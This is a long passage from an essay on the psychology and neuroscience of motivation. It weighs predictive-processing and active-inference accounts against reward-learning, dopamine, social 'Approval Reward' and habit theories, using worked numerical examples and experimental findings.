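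A supporter can reply, as Van de Cruys and colleagues do, that people also learn when to revise a prediction and when to act on it. People learn many exceptions, so a long list of them may not refute the theory. It is harder to explain what the exceptions have in common. Contaminated water, seawater and a stranger's glass are all things the person doesn't want to drink, but a list of predictions doesn't record that.

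Klein concludes in *What do predictive coders want?* that attempts to solve the dark room problem within such a system either get the facts wrong or demand more computation than a brain could do. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note, adds a worry about speed. When a lion is approaching, a brain that works by guessing and correcting the error may take too long. It needs many rounds if each correction carries little information, and if each carries a lot, the brain might as well have sent the full picture in the first place. This is a problem for brains that pass on nothing except errors, but a theory of motivation needn't assume that brains work this way.

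### Choosing among plans

In 2015, Friston and several colleagues published a version of active inference in which the agent compares plans before acting. Junker and colleagues call this preference predictive processing. The agent gives each plan a score, its expected free energy, and the lower the score, the more likely the agent is to follow the plan:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts under a plan differ from the outcomes it prefers. The theory represents these preferences as probabilities. If Q is the predicted probability of an outcome under the plan, and P is the probability that represents the agent's preference for it, then risk is the sum of Q × ln(Q ÷ P) over all outcomes. Risk is zero when the predicted and preferred probabilities are identical.

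Suppose a woman's preferences give coffee a probability of 0.88 and no coffee a probability of 0.12. If she stays at her desk, she is certain to have no coffee, and the risk is ln(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.1. If she goes to a machine that works half the time, the risk is about 0.43. In the simplest form of the theory, the probability of each plan is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus its score. If neither plan involves ambiguity, she goes to the machine about 84% of the time.

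Ambiguity measures how uncertain an agent's observations would be even if it knew what situation it was in. For example, an agent that can see ten different things and has no favourites would give each a preferred probability of one tenth. It could choose between a dark room, a screen of random static that shows any of the ten at any moment, and a gallery, where it doesn't know which of ten pictures it will come to but will see that picture clearly.

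| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Random static | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gallery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dark room isn't ambiguous, because darkness always looks the same. It scores badly because the agent would see only one thing, while its preferences are spread over ten. The static offers variety, but the agent can't learn anything from it. The agent therefore goes to the gallery, showing the kind of curiosity Seth and colleagues have in mind. An agent with a strong preference for darkness would go to the dark room instead. This version can also account for people listening to a song they know by heart, since hearing it can be one of their preferred outcomes.

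### A reward rewritten as a probability

The 0.88 and 0.12 in the coffee example came from rewards. If coffee is worth 2 to the woman and no coffee is worth 0, raising *e* to the power of each reward gives about 7.39 and 1. Dividing each result by their total of 8.39 gives about 0.88 and 0.12.

Taking natural logarithms turns the probabilities back into rewards. The logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12 are about −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, just as the original rewards did. Only this difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities. Once the scale is fixed, any table of rewards can be converted into probabilities over outcomes, and any set of probabilities can be converted into rewards as long as none of them is zero.

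The two theories sometimes recommend different acts. Someone who maximises reward prefers certain coffee to an 88% chance of it. Someone who minimises risk prefers the 88% chance, because it matches her preferences exactly, while certain coffee has a risk of about 0.13. But this difference is in how she uses the numbers. We would predict the same choices if we described the risk minimiser as someone who likes coffee and also gets a bonus for variety. So we can't tell from the mathematics whether the 0.88 is something she believes or something she wants.

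Williams and Rowe (2025), in *Apathy as a failure of active inference*, suggest that patients with certain neurological disorders become apathetic because their prior expectations about the outcomes of action have too little precision, so that acting and not acting seem to lead to similar outcomes. They reject the common view that rewards affect these patients less or that effort puts them off. But patients' choices alone might not distinguish the two explanations, because flattening expectations of 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.55 and 0.45 is equivalent to shrinking the difference in reward from 2 to about 0.2. Researchers would need some other measure of what the patients expect.

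### Whether this version still contains desires

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their textbook that on this approach a preference is simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues think the model itself contradicts this. "Belief" is a technical term here for a set of probabilities, which can have the direction of fit of an ordinary belief or of a desire, depending on how the rest of the system uses it.

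In the standard computer models, one table stores what the agent expects to observe in each situation, another stores how situations change when it acts, and a third stores its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red and lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it correctly learns to expect blue everywhere. Its preference for red doesn't change, and it would still choose any plan that offered some red. So it has one state that changes with the evidence and another that persists despite it and guides action, which is how Michael Smith distinguished beliefs from desires. Junker and colleagues report that a 2022 article in *Synthese* by Ryan Smith and others similarly concluded that parts of the formula for expected free energy play the role of desires in the everyday sense.

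The argument is convincing about the model, but it shows less about people. The agent's preference for red survives partly because the standard model has no rule for changing it. In 2021 Sajid and colleagues supplied such a rule, under which the agent learns to prefer what it most often observes. This is relevant to the idea that self-images cause behaviour. Junker and colleagues illustrate the rule with a diner who orders at random in an Italian village, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and starts to order it more. Eventually he concludes that he is someone who enjoys spaghetti, and he eats it for the rest of his life.

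This seems wrong as an account of taste, since one bite can put somebody off a dish for good. Sajid and colleagues themselves found that an agent which met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. The rule also fails to describe the woman with the tax forms. It implies that after enough idle Saturdays she would come to prefer them and stop wanting the return done, but her case is puzzling because she still wants it done.

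Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can explain somebody who expects one thing and wants another only if preferences change by a different rule from beliefs, because under the same rule the two will tend to converge. But with separate rules, the theory includes both beliefs and desires.

Some recent replies accept that motivation needs a special place and try to explain it in terms of predictions. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others, and they connect that priority with feeling. The preprint *Born to Act* argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. It defines desire as a chain of inferences that begins with how the person's feelings are changing and ends with how much precision to give each plan. These proposals may well describe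 how wanting works in the brain. But if a process uses feelings to select which plans are carried out, and can favour an outcome the person doesn't expect, it has the role of a desire even if every step in it is an inference.

Friston's free-energy principle, which Byrnes dismissed in his exchange with Sotala, is more general still. It holds that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as though it were predicting its surroundings. Yon and colleagues point out that this would be as true of a bacterium or a birch tree as of a brain. On one reading, the principle describes the mechanism inside all these things and leaves no room for goals or rewards. On a weaker reading, it means only that we can describe them this way, whatever happens inside them. Junker and colleagues note that the weaker reading is compatible with desires. But that reading doesn't help explain the woman's Saturday,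 because it would be equally true of her if she did her taxes.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting oneself

"My hand is at the mug", "I am not hungry" and "I am lazy" are all predictions in the theory's broad sense, but they are about very different things. The first is about a sensation, and reflexes can turn it into movement fairly directly. The second is about an outcome, and a rat can make it without any beliefs about its own character. Only "I am lazy" belongs to a self-model in the sense that matters to Sotala.

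In principle, a sentence like that could cause movement. The woman's self-image might lead her to predict that someone like her will leave the forms alone, then that she will pick up her phone, and then the feeling of the phone in her hand, which her reflexes would bring about by moving her arm. The theory allows for this because it holds that abstract predictions shape more specific ones. But evidence about how people move their arms supports only the last step, from the predicted feeling to the movement. That step would work the same way if a desire for distraction had produced the prediction.

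The placebo response is probably the best example of a high-level expectation that affects the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite experiments in which people who confidently expected pain relief showed changes as far down as the spinal cord, and in which the effect varied with their confidence. So an expectation can have physical effects without the person setting out to produce them. However, the expectation in these experiments was about a sensation, and a welcome one.

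*Controlled Optimism* also has an example that is about the self. A child sees herself as a maths whiz, finds out that she isn't very good at maths, and revises her view. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe this as a goal turning into a belief. It may be simpler to say that from the start she both believed she was good at maths and wanted to be. The discovery changed the belief, and may or may not have changed the desire. The example doesn't show that her picture of herself made her do the maths.

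In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, suggests that many small processes in the brain each track something, such as hunger or social status, predict a desirable state for it, and prompt action when the prediction fails. He says that someone whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that lead to failure, because failing reduces the prediction error. Kulveit calls the account his best guess, says he has no formal training in neuroscience, and offers no evidence for this case in particular.

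His case is a version of the overdrinking problem. Sun and Firestone consider that consequence of the theory absurd, while Kulveit uses it to explain what happens to some people. Both could be right if the consequence is rare, but then the theory needs an account of what makes these people different. Kulveit's own account makes that harder, because the processes in it predict *desirable* states, and failure isn't desirable. A commenter on the post objected that even under predictive processing, people don't simply do what they have learned to expect of themselves regardless of what leads to pleasure.

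It is also unclear whether Kulveit's person predicts an outcome or something about herself. She could think "This will go badly" because she believes the world is hostile, even if she considers herself competent. "I am someone who fails", by contrast, is a self-prediction of the kind Sotala describes. Either thought could also lead to failure in the ordinary way, by persuading her that there is no point in trying.

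Changing how confident people are in a prediction about themselves might help distinguish these explanations from Kulveit's. Suppose researchers could make a woman more certain that she will drink too much tonight, without changing how much she wants a drink. If she uses the prediction as information and still thinks precautions work, they should find that she takes more of them. If the prediction acts as a command, she should end up drinking more, even when precautions are easily available.

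## The theory that reward shapes what people want, including their self-image

The woman who leaves her bank cards at home before a night out wants a clear head in the morning. Prediction theories have trouble explaining where that preference comes from. Reward theories offer a simple explanation, which is that people come to want what their brains have rewarded and whatever they have learned leads to it. Decades of evidence support this for food, drink and relief. Byrnes extends it to self-image by proposing that people find it rewarding to be someone others would approve of. That would explain why people live up to a flattering picture of themselves. It is harder for him to explain why they also act on an unflattering one, such as "I am lazy", although shame may be part of the reason.

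### How a reward builds a want

The simplest version of the theory is one line of arithmetic. Let V be the value that a person has learned to expect from an act, and let r be the reward that the act brings this time. Then

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means the result replaces the old V. The term r − V is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to the old V.

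Suppose the woman with the tax forms puts them back in the drawer for the first time. She expects nothing from this, so V is 0, but she feels relief worth 10. If α is 0.2, V rises to 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The next time, the same relief exceeds her expectation by only 8, and V rises to 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6. After ten evenings V is about 8.9, and the same relief would now raise it only slightly. If she then feels no relief one evening, perhaps because the tax office has just rung, the error is −8.9 and V drops to about 7.1.

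Reward theorists also use predictions, since V is one, but V predicts reward rather than what the woman will do. To explain her behaviour, they must also assume that people tend to choose acts with a higher V. If starting the return has a V of 4 and the drawer has a higher one, she will usually choose the drawer, even if she has no opinion about what sort of person she is.

### Evidence from dopamine

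Much of the evidence that brains use something like this rule concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews recordings of these neurons in rodents and monkeys. The neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. If a light reliably comes before the reward, the burst at the reward shrinks over repeated trials, and a burst at the light appears instead. When an expected reward fails to arrive, firing drops. The rule predicts this pattern if the brain calculates errors from moment to moment, so that the light itself counts as better than expected.

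An experiment with monkeys tested the rule more severely. The monkeys first learned that a cue, A, came before juice. The experimenters then showed A together with a new cue, X, and gave the same juice. V is the sum of the values of all the cues shown, so A already accounted for all the juice. There was no error, so the monkeys should have learned nothing about X. For comparison, the experimenters showed two new cues, B and Y, together before the same juice. When the monkeys later saw X and Y separately, they responded more to Y, and their dopamine neurons fired strongly at Y but not at X.

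Recordings can't show that dopamine causes the learning, but researchers can now switch dopamine neurons on and off with light. In one experiment with rats, researchers activated the neurons as food arrived after A and X, and the rats learned about X after all. In another, the rats got as much food as they expected, but researchers briefly silenced the neurons as it arrived. Afterwards the rats responded less to the cues, as they normally do after getting less food than expected.

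Some psychologists think that animals learn about X but hold back from responding to it because A is the better predictor. If so, the weak dopamine response to X might reflect the comparison between the cues instead of driving learning. Nasser and colleagues think the activation experiment counts against this, because the extra dopamine during training changed how the rats responded later, without stimulation.

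### Acts that have paid and acts that might pay

A hungry rat doesn't have to learn that food is good. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that there are around 100 innate rewards and punishers, including pain and pleasant touch, each specified by different genes. Other things become rewarding by association. The sight of food, for example, becomes attractive because its taste follows.

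The update rule describes how an animal learns that an act brings a reward. This learning is slow, because V changes only when the animal performs the act and experiences the result. Planning can be much faster. Rolls notes that when researchers run the outcome test early in training, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food won't work for it on the next occasion. The update rule can't explain this, because the animal hasn't had a chance to learn that working is no longer worthwhile, so V should be as high as before. The animal must be combining what it knows about the act's consequences with how much it wants them now.

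Planning lets a reward theorist explain acts that have never brought any reward. The woman may never have finished a tax return early, so she has no learned V for doing so. She can still work out that it would spare her a fine, and she dislikes losing money. Byrnes traces behaviour to past reinforcement "directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" presumably includes cases like this.

### Dopamine without reward

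Recent evidence complicates the link between dopamine and reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played 14 rats four sounds in fixed pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D. No food followed, and the rats didn't spend more time at the food port during one sound than another. All four sounds at first produced a burst of dopamine. Over 12 trials the bursts shrank, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound, shrank faster and further than those for A and C.

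The rats heard all the sounds equally often, so familiarity doesn't explain the difference. The researchers then reversed the order of the pairs for five other rats, and the response to B and D, which now came without warning, returned at once. For six more rats, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to the second sound rose again, though it took a few seconds to develop. So the dopamine response depended on which sound the rats had learned to expect, even though none of the sounds had been followed by a reward.

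Unlike the response to a food cue, the response to A and C didn't grow with training. Costa and colleagues argue that it should have grown if, as a critic could say, new sounds are rewarding in themselves because they might carry useful information.

This makes it risky to infer a reward from a burst of dopamine. If someone found such a burst when people behave in character, it wouldn't follow that behaving in character is rewarding. It might only mean that the brain was registering an error of some other kind. (Other researchers have reported dopamine signals that track errors about an animal's own actions, which matter for explaining habits.)

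But the rest of the experiment doesn't suggest that predictions alone move animals. Costa and colleagues next taught the rats that B led to sugar pellets. In the final test, the six control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although neither sound had ever led directly to food. They must have learned at the start that A leads to B, and this knowledge affected their visits to the port only once B was worth something. On the Humean theory, the prediction supplied information and the desire supplied the motive. However, the researchers measured only visits to the food port, so they could have missed other effects of the prediction alone on the rats' behaviour.

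### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and for liking it, so the r in the update rule may not stand for pleasure. In a 1998 study, they used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains. Rats in this condition stop eating and starve unless they are fed by tube. Berridge and Robinson then put sugar water or bitter quinine directly into the rats' mouths and watched their faces. Healthy rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at quinine, and the treated rats did the same. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted food enough to go and get it.

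This evidence about pleasure is indirect because it relies on facial movements, and losing dopamine also makes it harder for rats to move. But the treated rats could move their mouths normally, and when the researchers made them ill after a sweet taste, they learned to react to that taste with disgust. This suggests that animals can learn some new likes and dislikes with hardly any dopamine, so the error signals in the monkey and rat experiments can't explain all reward learning.

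Berridge and Robinson also applied their distinction to addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so cravings grow even though the pleasure stays the same or fades.

It is hard to explain addiction as prediction alone. Suppose a man takes a drug expecting that he won't enjoy it and will feel worse tomorrow, and he is right. His behaviour doesn't fulfil a prediction of pleasure, because he made none. A defender can say that he predicts taking the drug, and that years of repetition have made this prediction very precise. That could explain why his hand goes to the usual pocket at the usual time. It is a weaker explanation of what he does when his dealer moves away. He crosses the city, borrows money from a stranger and finds a new dealer, none of which he has done before. He may also be just as certain that he'll lose his keys this month, but he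 makes no effort to lose them, so certainty doesn't seem enough to explain his effort to get the drug.

A better defence starts from the view, held by some supporters of active inference, that dopamine helps set the precision of plans. A drug that releases dopamine could then strengthen the plan to take it, whatever outcome the man expects. The same idea would explain Berridge and Robinson's rats, which had too little dopamine to give any plan enough weight. But a state that makes someone pursue a thing by whatever means he can find, whether or not he expects any good from it, is close to what Berridge and Robinson call wanting, so this defence amounts to a possible mechanism for desire, described in terms of prediction.

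The addict is a problem for the simplest reward theory too. If r were pleasure, V should fall towards zero once the pleasure had gone, and he should eventually stop taking the drug. Reward theorists usually reply that r is a brain signal that normally accompanies pleasure but can occur without it. Costa and colleagues describe one of the main hypotheses about addiction, which is that the drug drives the release of dopamine and so creates an abnormal reward signal. The reply is reasonable here because researchers can measure dopamine without waiting to see whether somebody takes the drug, but it is much less informative when nobody has measured the reward.

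### Approval as an innate reward

Byrnes also treats reward as a signal in the brain. In *Social drives 1*, he says that eating cheese will probably trigger reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. Innate drives are circuits deep in the brain that produce these signals. When a signal arrives, whatever the person was just thinking about comes to seem good in itself. This is a desire, such as the desire for world peace or a nap. He says people promptly unlearn a desire that stops predicting reward.

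Byrnes thinks that one innate drive responds to other people's feelings. The blog version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a man called Ahmed. Wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure is compassion, and wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about you is wanting him to like you. Byrnes suggests that a single circuit produces both desires, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed is probably thinking about you. He uses the term Approval Reward for the signals people get when somebody seems to feel good about them. These signals are strongest when that person is a friend or an idol.

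Most of the time no friend or idol is watching, so the theory has to cover imagined approval too. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a thought could trigger a reward. Seeing a big spider is innately unpleasant. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. He therefore proposes that the brain generalises *before* it sends the reward signal, so that believing a spider is nearby is also punishing. In the same way, someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward immediately.

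*Social drives 2* applies this to self-image. Byrnes argues that thinking about oneself usually involves picturing oneself from the outside, so it brings in what other people would think. For example, someone might like both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will come to see walking as what she truly wants and reading as an addiction she gives in to. Among bookish friends, she would see it the other way round. Byrnes thinks this division also predicts what she will use willpower to do and what she would change about herself if she could.

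On this account, pride is the feeling of giving oneself Approval Reward by imagining approval. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. The number is a guess, and some of his evidence comes from introspection. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he has a strong urge to reread it immediately, and he now thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

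### Saving for a car

Byrnes's clearest example is in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a post mainly about how future AI might differ from people. Someone is saving money to buy a car in three months. She feels proud while she saves, and she tells her friends about the plan and her progress, or at least imagines telling them. Byrnes therefore thinks it is unlikely that she is accepting something unpleasant now for the sake of a later reward.

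Suppose, using invented numbers, that she loses 3 units of enjoyment by turning down dinner with friends tonight and gains 4 from the pride of sticking to the plan. She is 1 unit better off this evening, even before she gets any benefit from the car. Without the pride, she would be 3 units worse off tonight and would need some other reason to stay in.

Byrnes makes a good argument that there must be an immediate motive. He points out that an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never been a doctor, so the reward of being one can't have reinforced the choice. This rules out the simple update rule as an explanation, but planning could still explain the choice. The saver can picture herself driving to the coast and want that. Byrnes would presumably reply that the picture has to be rewarding now to motivate her now. But he already holds that thoughts can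 trigger rewards, so the thought of driving could be rewarding whatever her friends think of cars.

He also observes that people are suspicious of anyone who follows a long-term plan that earns no approval, and tend to look for a hidden motive. If so, that shows what people expect of each other, which may differ from what actually motivates them. A more informative test would compare the car buyer with a man who is secretly saving the same amount for a hair transplant that his friends would laugh at. If people like him gave up far more often than people like her, despite wanting their purchases just as much, that would suggest approval has the effect Byrnes describes. If they saved equally well, looking forward to the purchase would seem to be enough to keep people saving.

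### Pride and shame in place of self-prediction

By the sixth week, the woman says "I'm a saver now" when she turns down dinner. On the self-prediction account, she stays in because she expects a saver to. On Byrnes's account, it feels good to think of herself as a saver, and she would lose that feeling if she went out. Her apparent self-prediction is then a desire to be someone she can be proud of. The same explanation applies to the woman who helped her friend move house because she is "someone who keeps promises".

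On Byrnes's account, her self-model is still one of the causes. She gets her idea of what a saver does from it, and her motive from pride. So the self-description test is as ambiguous here as it was with the promise-keeper.

The accounts should make different predictions about self-descriptions that nobody is proud of. The people whom the woman with the tax forms admires wouldn't approve of her being lazy, so the thought "I am lazy" should be unpleasant. If Approval Reward were the only link between her self-image and her behaviour, calling herself lazy ought to push her to start on the forms.

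Shame could also have the opposite effect. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 2* that disapproval gives people a motive to avoid noticing it, for example by not paying attention or by losing touch with friends who disapprove. The forms on the table remind the woman that she is lazy. Putting them in the drawer ends that thought, and the relief makes her more likely to put them away again. On this explanation, her self-description helps cause the delay only because it is painful.

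The two accounts therefore make different predictions. Suppose she makes friends who find laziness charming, and after a while she doesn't mind calling herself lazy. If shame caused the delays, they should get shorter, because the forms no longer remind her of anything painful. If she was acting as she expects a lazy person to act, the delays should continue as before. But her new friends might also give her a reason to be proud of being late, which could keep the delays going even if shame originally caused them.

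### What would count against the reward account

Byrnes presents the brain circuit in this theory as a hypothesis. The preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) has "a sketch" in its title. It draws on research about several parts of the brain, including the amygdala and the brainstem. But Byrnes says in the comments under *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that he thinks sort other people into friends and enemies. The dopamine experiments don't provide this evidence, because the animals in them were learning about food and juice.

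The broader idea that pride affects decisions doesn't depend on his circuit. *Pride*, a page by evolutionary psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, starts from the premise that our ancestors' survival depended on how much their group valued them. They had to weigh an act's direct benefits against its social consequences, and feelings such as pride and shame may bring an estimate of those consequences into the decision. This is a reason to expect something like Approval Reward to have evolved, but it doesn't explain how Approval Reward would work.

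Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another explanation of the same behaviour, in which people have a dedicated "norm system" that picks up the rules of those around them, keeps their behaviour in line with those rules, and makes them punish people who break them. Someone with such a system might keep a promise without imagining anybody's approval. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that punishing rule-breakers must have begun for some reason other than winning approval, because nobody would expect approval for it if they had never seen it done. Byrnes agreed that this needed explaining. He suggested that people first got angry at whoever made their own lives worse, and that others then learned to read such anger as a sign of what a person values.

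That is a sensible reply, but it also shows how easily the account can be extended to fit a new case. If someone behaves well when alone, Byrnes can say that she is imagining an audience, perhaps without noticing. If she rebels against everyone she knows, he thinks she is almost certainly following norms from somewhere else, such as a film character, a historical figure or the ideal of being authentic. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus. Byrnes also allows that some pride begins with enjoying the activity itself. A child might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children are keen on them, or because she loves the films and that love has become part of her self-image.

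Each of these suggestions may be true of somebody, but with all of them available, an inventive enough observer could find an approving audience for almost any act. The claim that all motivation ultimately comes from reward is even broader, because it also covers relief, food, curiosity and rewards nobody has identified yet. As with desire, if people may infer the reward from the act, the claim can't explain any act because it would fit all of them.

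Byrnes does make some testable claims. He thinks that approval matters less when it comes from someone who seems unimportant. If so, people should be less likely to live up to a self-description when they imagine being judged by someone they don't care about. He also thinks that many sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward but feel hunger normally. They should therefore be much less inclined than other people to act in keeping with a self-image for its own sake. His claim that people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward is the most useful of these, because it applies to every kind of reward.

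The most damaging result for this theory would be self-consistent behaviour that brings disapproval and no other reward. For example, a man who thinks of himself as someone who ruins conversations might make cutting remarks at dinners, as he expects to, and hurt everyone he cares about. He takes no pride in being difficult, and the remarks don't relieve tension or get him out of dinners he dislikes. If he keeps doing this for years, and stops once he no longer sees himself this way, self-prediction explains his behaviour better than reward does. People who seek out criticism that fits their low opinion of themselves may be real examples, if researchers can rule out the other benefits of being criticised.

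Researchers would also need to know how quickly such behaviour should fade. Suppose the remarks once made people laugh and had a V of 10, but now earn no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, V falls to about 1.1 after ten dinners, so if the man still makes the remarks, something else must be sustaining them. With a learning rate of 0.01, V is still about 9 after ten dinners, and the reward account predicts that he will persist. Unless researchers measure his learning rate separately, a defender of the reward account can always say that V has not had time to fall.

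## Habits: repeating an action because it is what one usually does

A man may keep making cutting remarks at dinners, although he gets nothing from them, because the effect of past rewards hasn't yet faded. He may also make them simply because he always has, which would make them a habit. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because of past repetition, largely regardless of how much the person values its outcome now.

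Some neuroscientists think that animals form habits by learning to predict their own actions, and a 2025 experiment on mice found a brain signal of the kind they expected. This finding is good evidence that predicting an action can help to produce it, an effect that Byrnes's account seems to leave out. But these predictions are about movements, not character, and the mice first needed rewards to learn which movements to make.

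### Making the food unattractive

Psychologists use the outcome test, which they call outcome devaluation, to identify habits. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the lever's pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, until each group avoided the kind it had eaten before falling ill. When they gave the rats the lever again, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's pellets pressed it less than the others did.

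Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so a rat couldn't learn from the test itself that pressing now led to something disgusting. It could hold back only by combining what it knew about the lever with its new disgust for the pellets. Its pressing was therefore goal-directed, meaning that it depended on the outcome the rat expected and how much the rat now valued that outcome.

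Adams reported in 1982 that practice can remove this flexibility. He let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before he made the food unattractive. In the test, the rats that had made 100 presses cut back, but those that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Rolls adds that once an action has become a habit, people perform it with few signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate, which suggests that they don't keenly want its outcome at the time.

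However, persistence in this test is only indirect evidence of a habit, because an animal that has forgotten which food the lever delivers will also keep pressing, and so will a person who is confused about the task.

### Looking for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people, who pressed buttons to earn chocolates or corn chips. One group trained for one day, in two eight-minute sessions, and another trained for three days, in twelve. The participants then ate one of the foods until they were sick of it, and pressed the buttons again without getting any food. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but the three-day group didn't, much like Adams's rats with 500 presses.

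Other researchers have struggled to get this result. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, some using published versions of the devaluation test and others using new ones. None showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the outcome's value. So a few days of practice in a laboratory doesn't reliably turn a person's button presses into a habit.

This doesn't show that people lack habits. A participant who has just eaten too much chocolate, and then sees a button for chocolate, can easily work out what the experimenters are interested in, and has plenty of time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues varied how long people had to respond. They taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, and then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. People who had practised the original keys for days could usually make the new response if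 they had long enough to prepare it, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond almost immediately.

Collingwood's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (2025), compared several models of these responses. The best model for most participants was one in which people learn to repeat what they have done, regardless of the reward it brought. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports a similar result for sequences of actions. The strength of the habit depended on how many times people had performed the sequence, and practice made them faster and more accurate.

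This modelling is evidence that repetition matters, but it is less direct evidence than a devaluation test would give, because the result depends on which models the researchers compared. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also finds a tendency to repeat actions that doesn't depend directly on past reward, and distinguishes it from the habits that devaluation experiments look for. Someone can lean towards a familiar choice and still give it up as soon as it stops being worthwhile. The paper suggests, however, that the tendency may contribute to the habits those experiments look for.

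### Stored value or predicted action

For years, the standard view in computational neuroscience was that Adams's rats learned a stored value between the hundredth and five-hundredth press, like the V that reward builds up. According to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, this view implies that people choose by that value without considering what they need at the moment or what the action will lead to.

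A stored value easily explains why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat. If a rat falls ill away from the lever, the stored value of pressing doesn't change.

Alternatively, the rat may have learned to predict that it will press the lever. Seeing the lever would lead its brain to expect a press, and this expectation would make a press more likely. Falling ill away from the lever wouldn't change that expectation either. Outcome devaluation can therefore distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, but it can't show which of these two explanations of habit is right.

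In a more useful experiment, researchers make food arrive whether or not the animal presses, or make each press delay the food. Well-trained animals are slow to stop pressing. Collingwood explains that this is a problem for the stored-value account, because the animal now experiences the results of pressing, so the value of pressing should fall below the value of doing nothing. A defender can again reply that the value hasn't had time to fall.

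Miller, Ludvig and colleagues add an argument from brain anatomy in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. Researchers can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed by switching off different brain regions. If habits were stored values and goal-directed actions came from planning, the signals for stored value and for planning should appear in correspondingly different regions. But they overlap a good deal, mostly in the regions that support goal-directed action. This suggests that stored values are part of goal-directed action, and that habits work in some other way.

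### A bakery that changes hands

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that habits grow stronger whenever an animal repeats an action, whatever the outcome. Collingwood sets out their rule, which looks almost the same as the rule for learning from reward. Let H be the strength of a habit in a particular situation, and let a be 1 if the person performs the action and 0 if she does something else. Then

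H ← H + α(a − H)

The action prediction error, a − H, is the difference between the action taken and the action expected in that situation. The learning rate α again sets how much of this error is corrected on each occasion.

Suppose a man begins stopping at a bakery every morning on his way to work. The buns are good, so each stop brings a reward of 1. Value (V) and habit (H) both start at 0 and have a learning rate of 0.1. On the first morning, the reward prediction error and the action prediction error are both 1, so V and H both rise to 0.1. They keep rising together because he stops every morning and gets the same reward each time. After 20 mornings, both are 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

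Then the bakery gets a new owner and the buns become inedible. If he keeps stopping there for another 20 mornings, V shrinks by a tenth each time because the reward is now 0. But H continues to rise because he is still performing the action.

| Mornings | Reward each morning | Value V | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0 for the last 20 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

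While the buns are good, nobody could tell from the numbers whether reward or repetition is strengthening the behaviour. The two explanations predict different results only when he repeats the action without the reward. If he started walking past as soon as the buns went bad, a would be 0 each morning, and H would fall from 0.88 to about 0.11 over 20 mornings.

The assumption that he keeps stopping is an important one, because by the fortieth morning he has little reason to. In the model that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose, the habit itself can supply part of the push. Value and habit each contribute to the drive towards an action, and a weight w divides the influence between them. In simplified form,

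drive = 5 × [w × H + (1 − w) × V]

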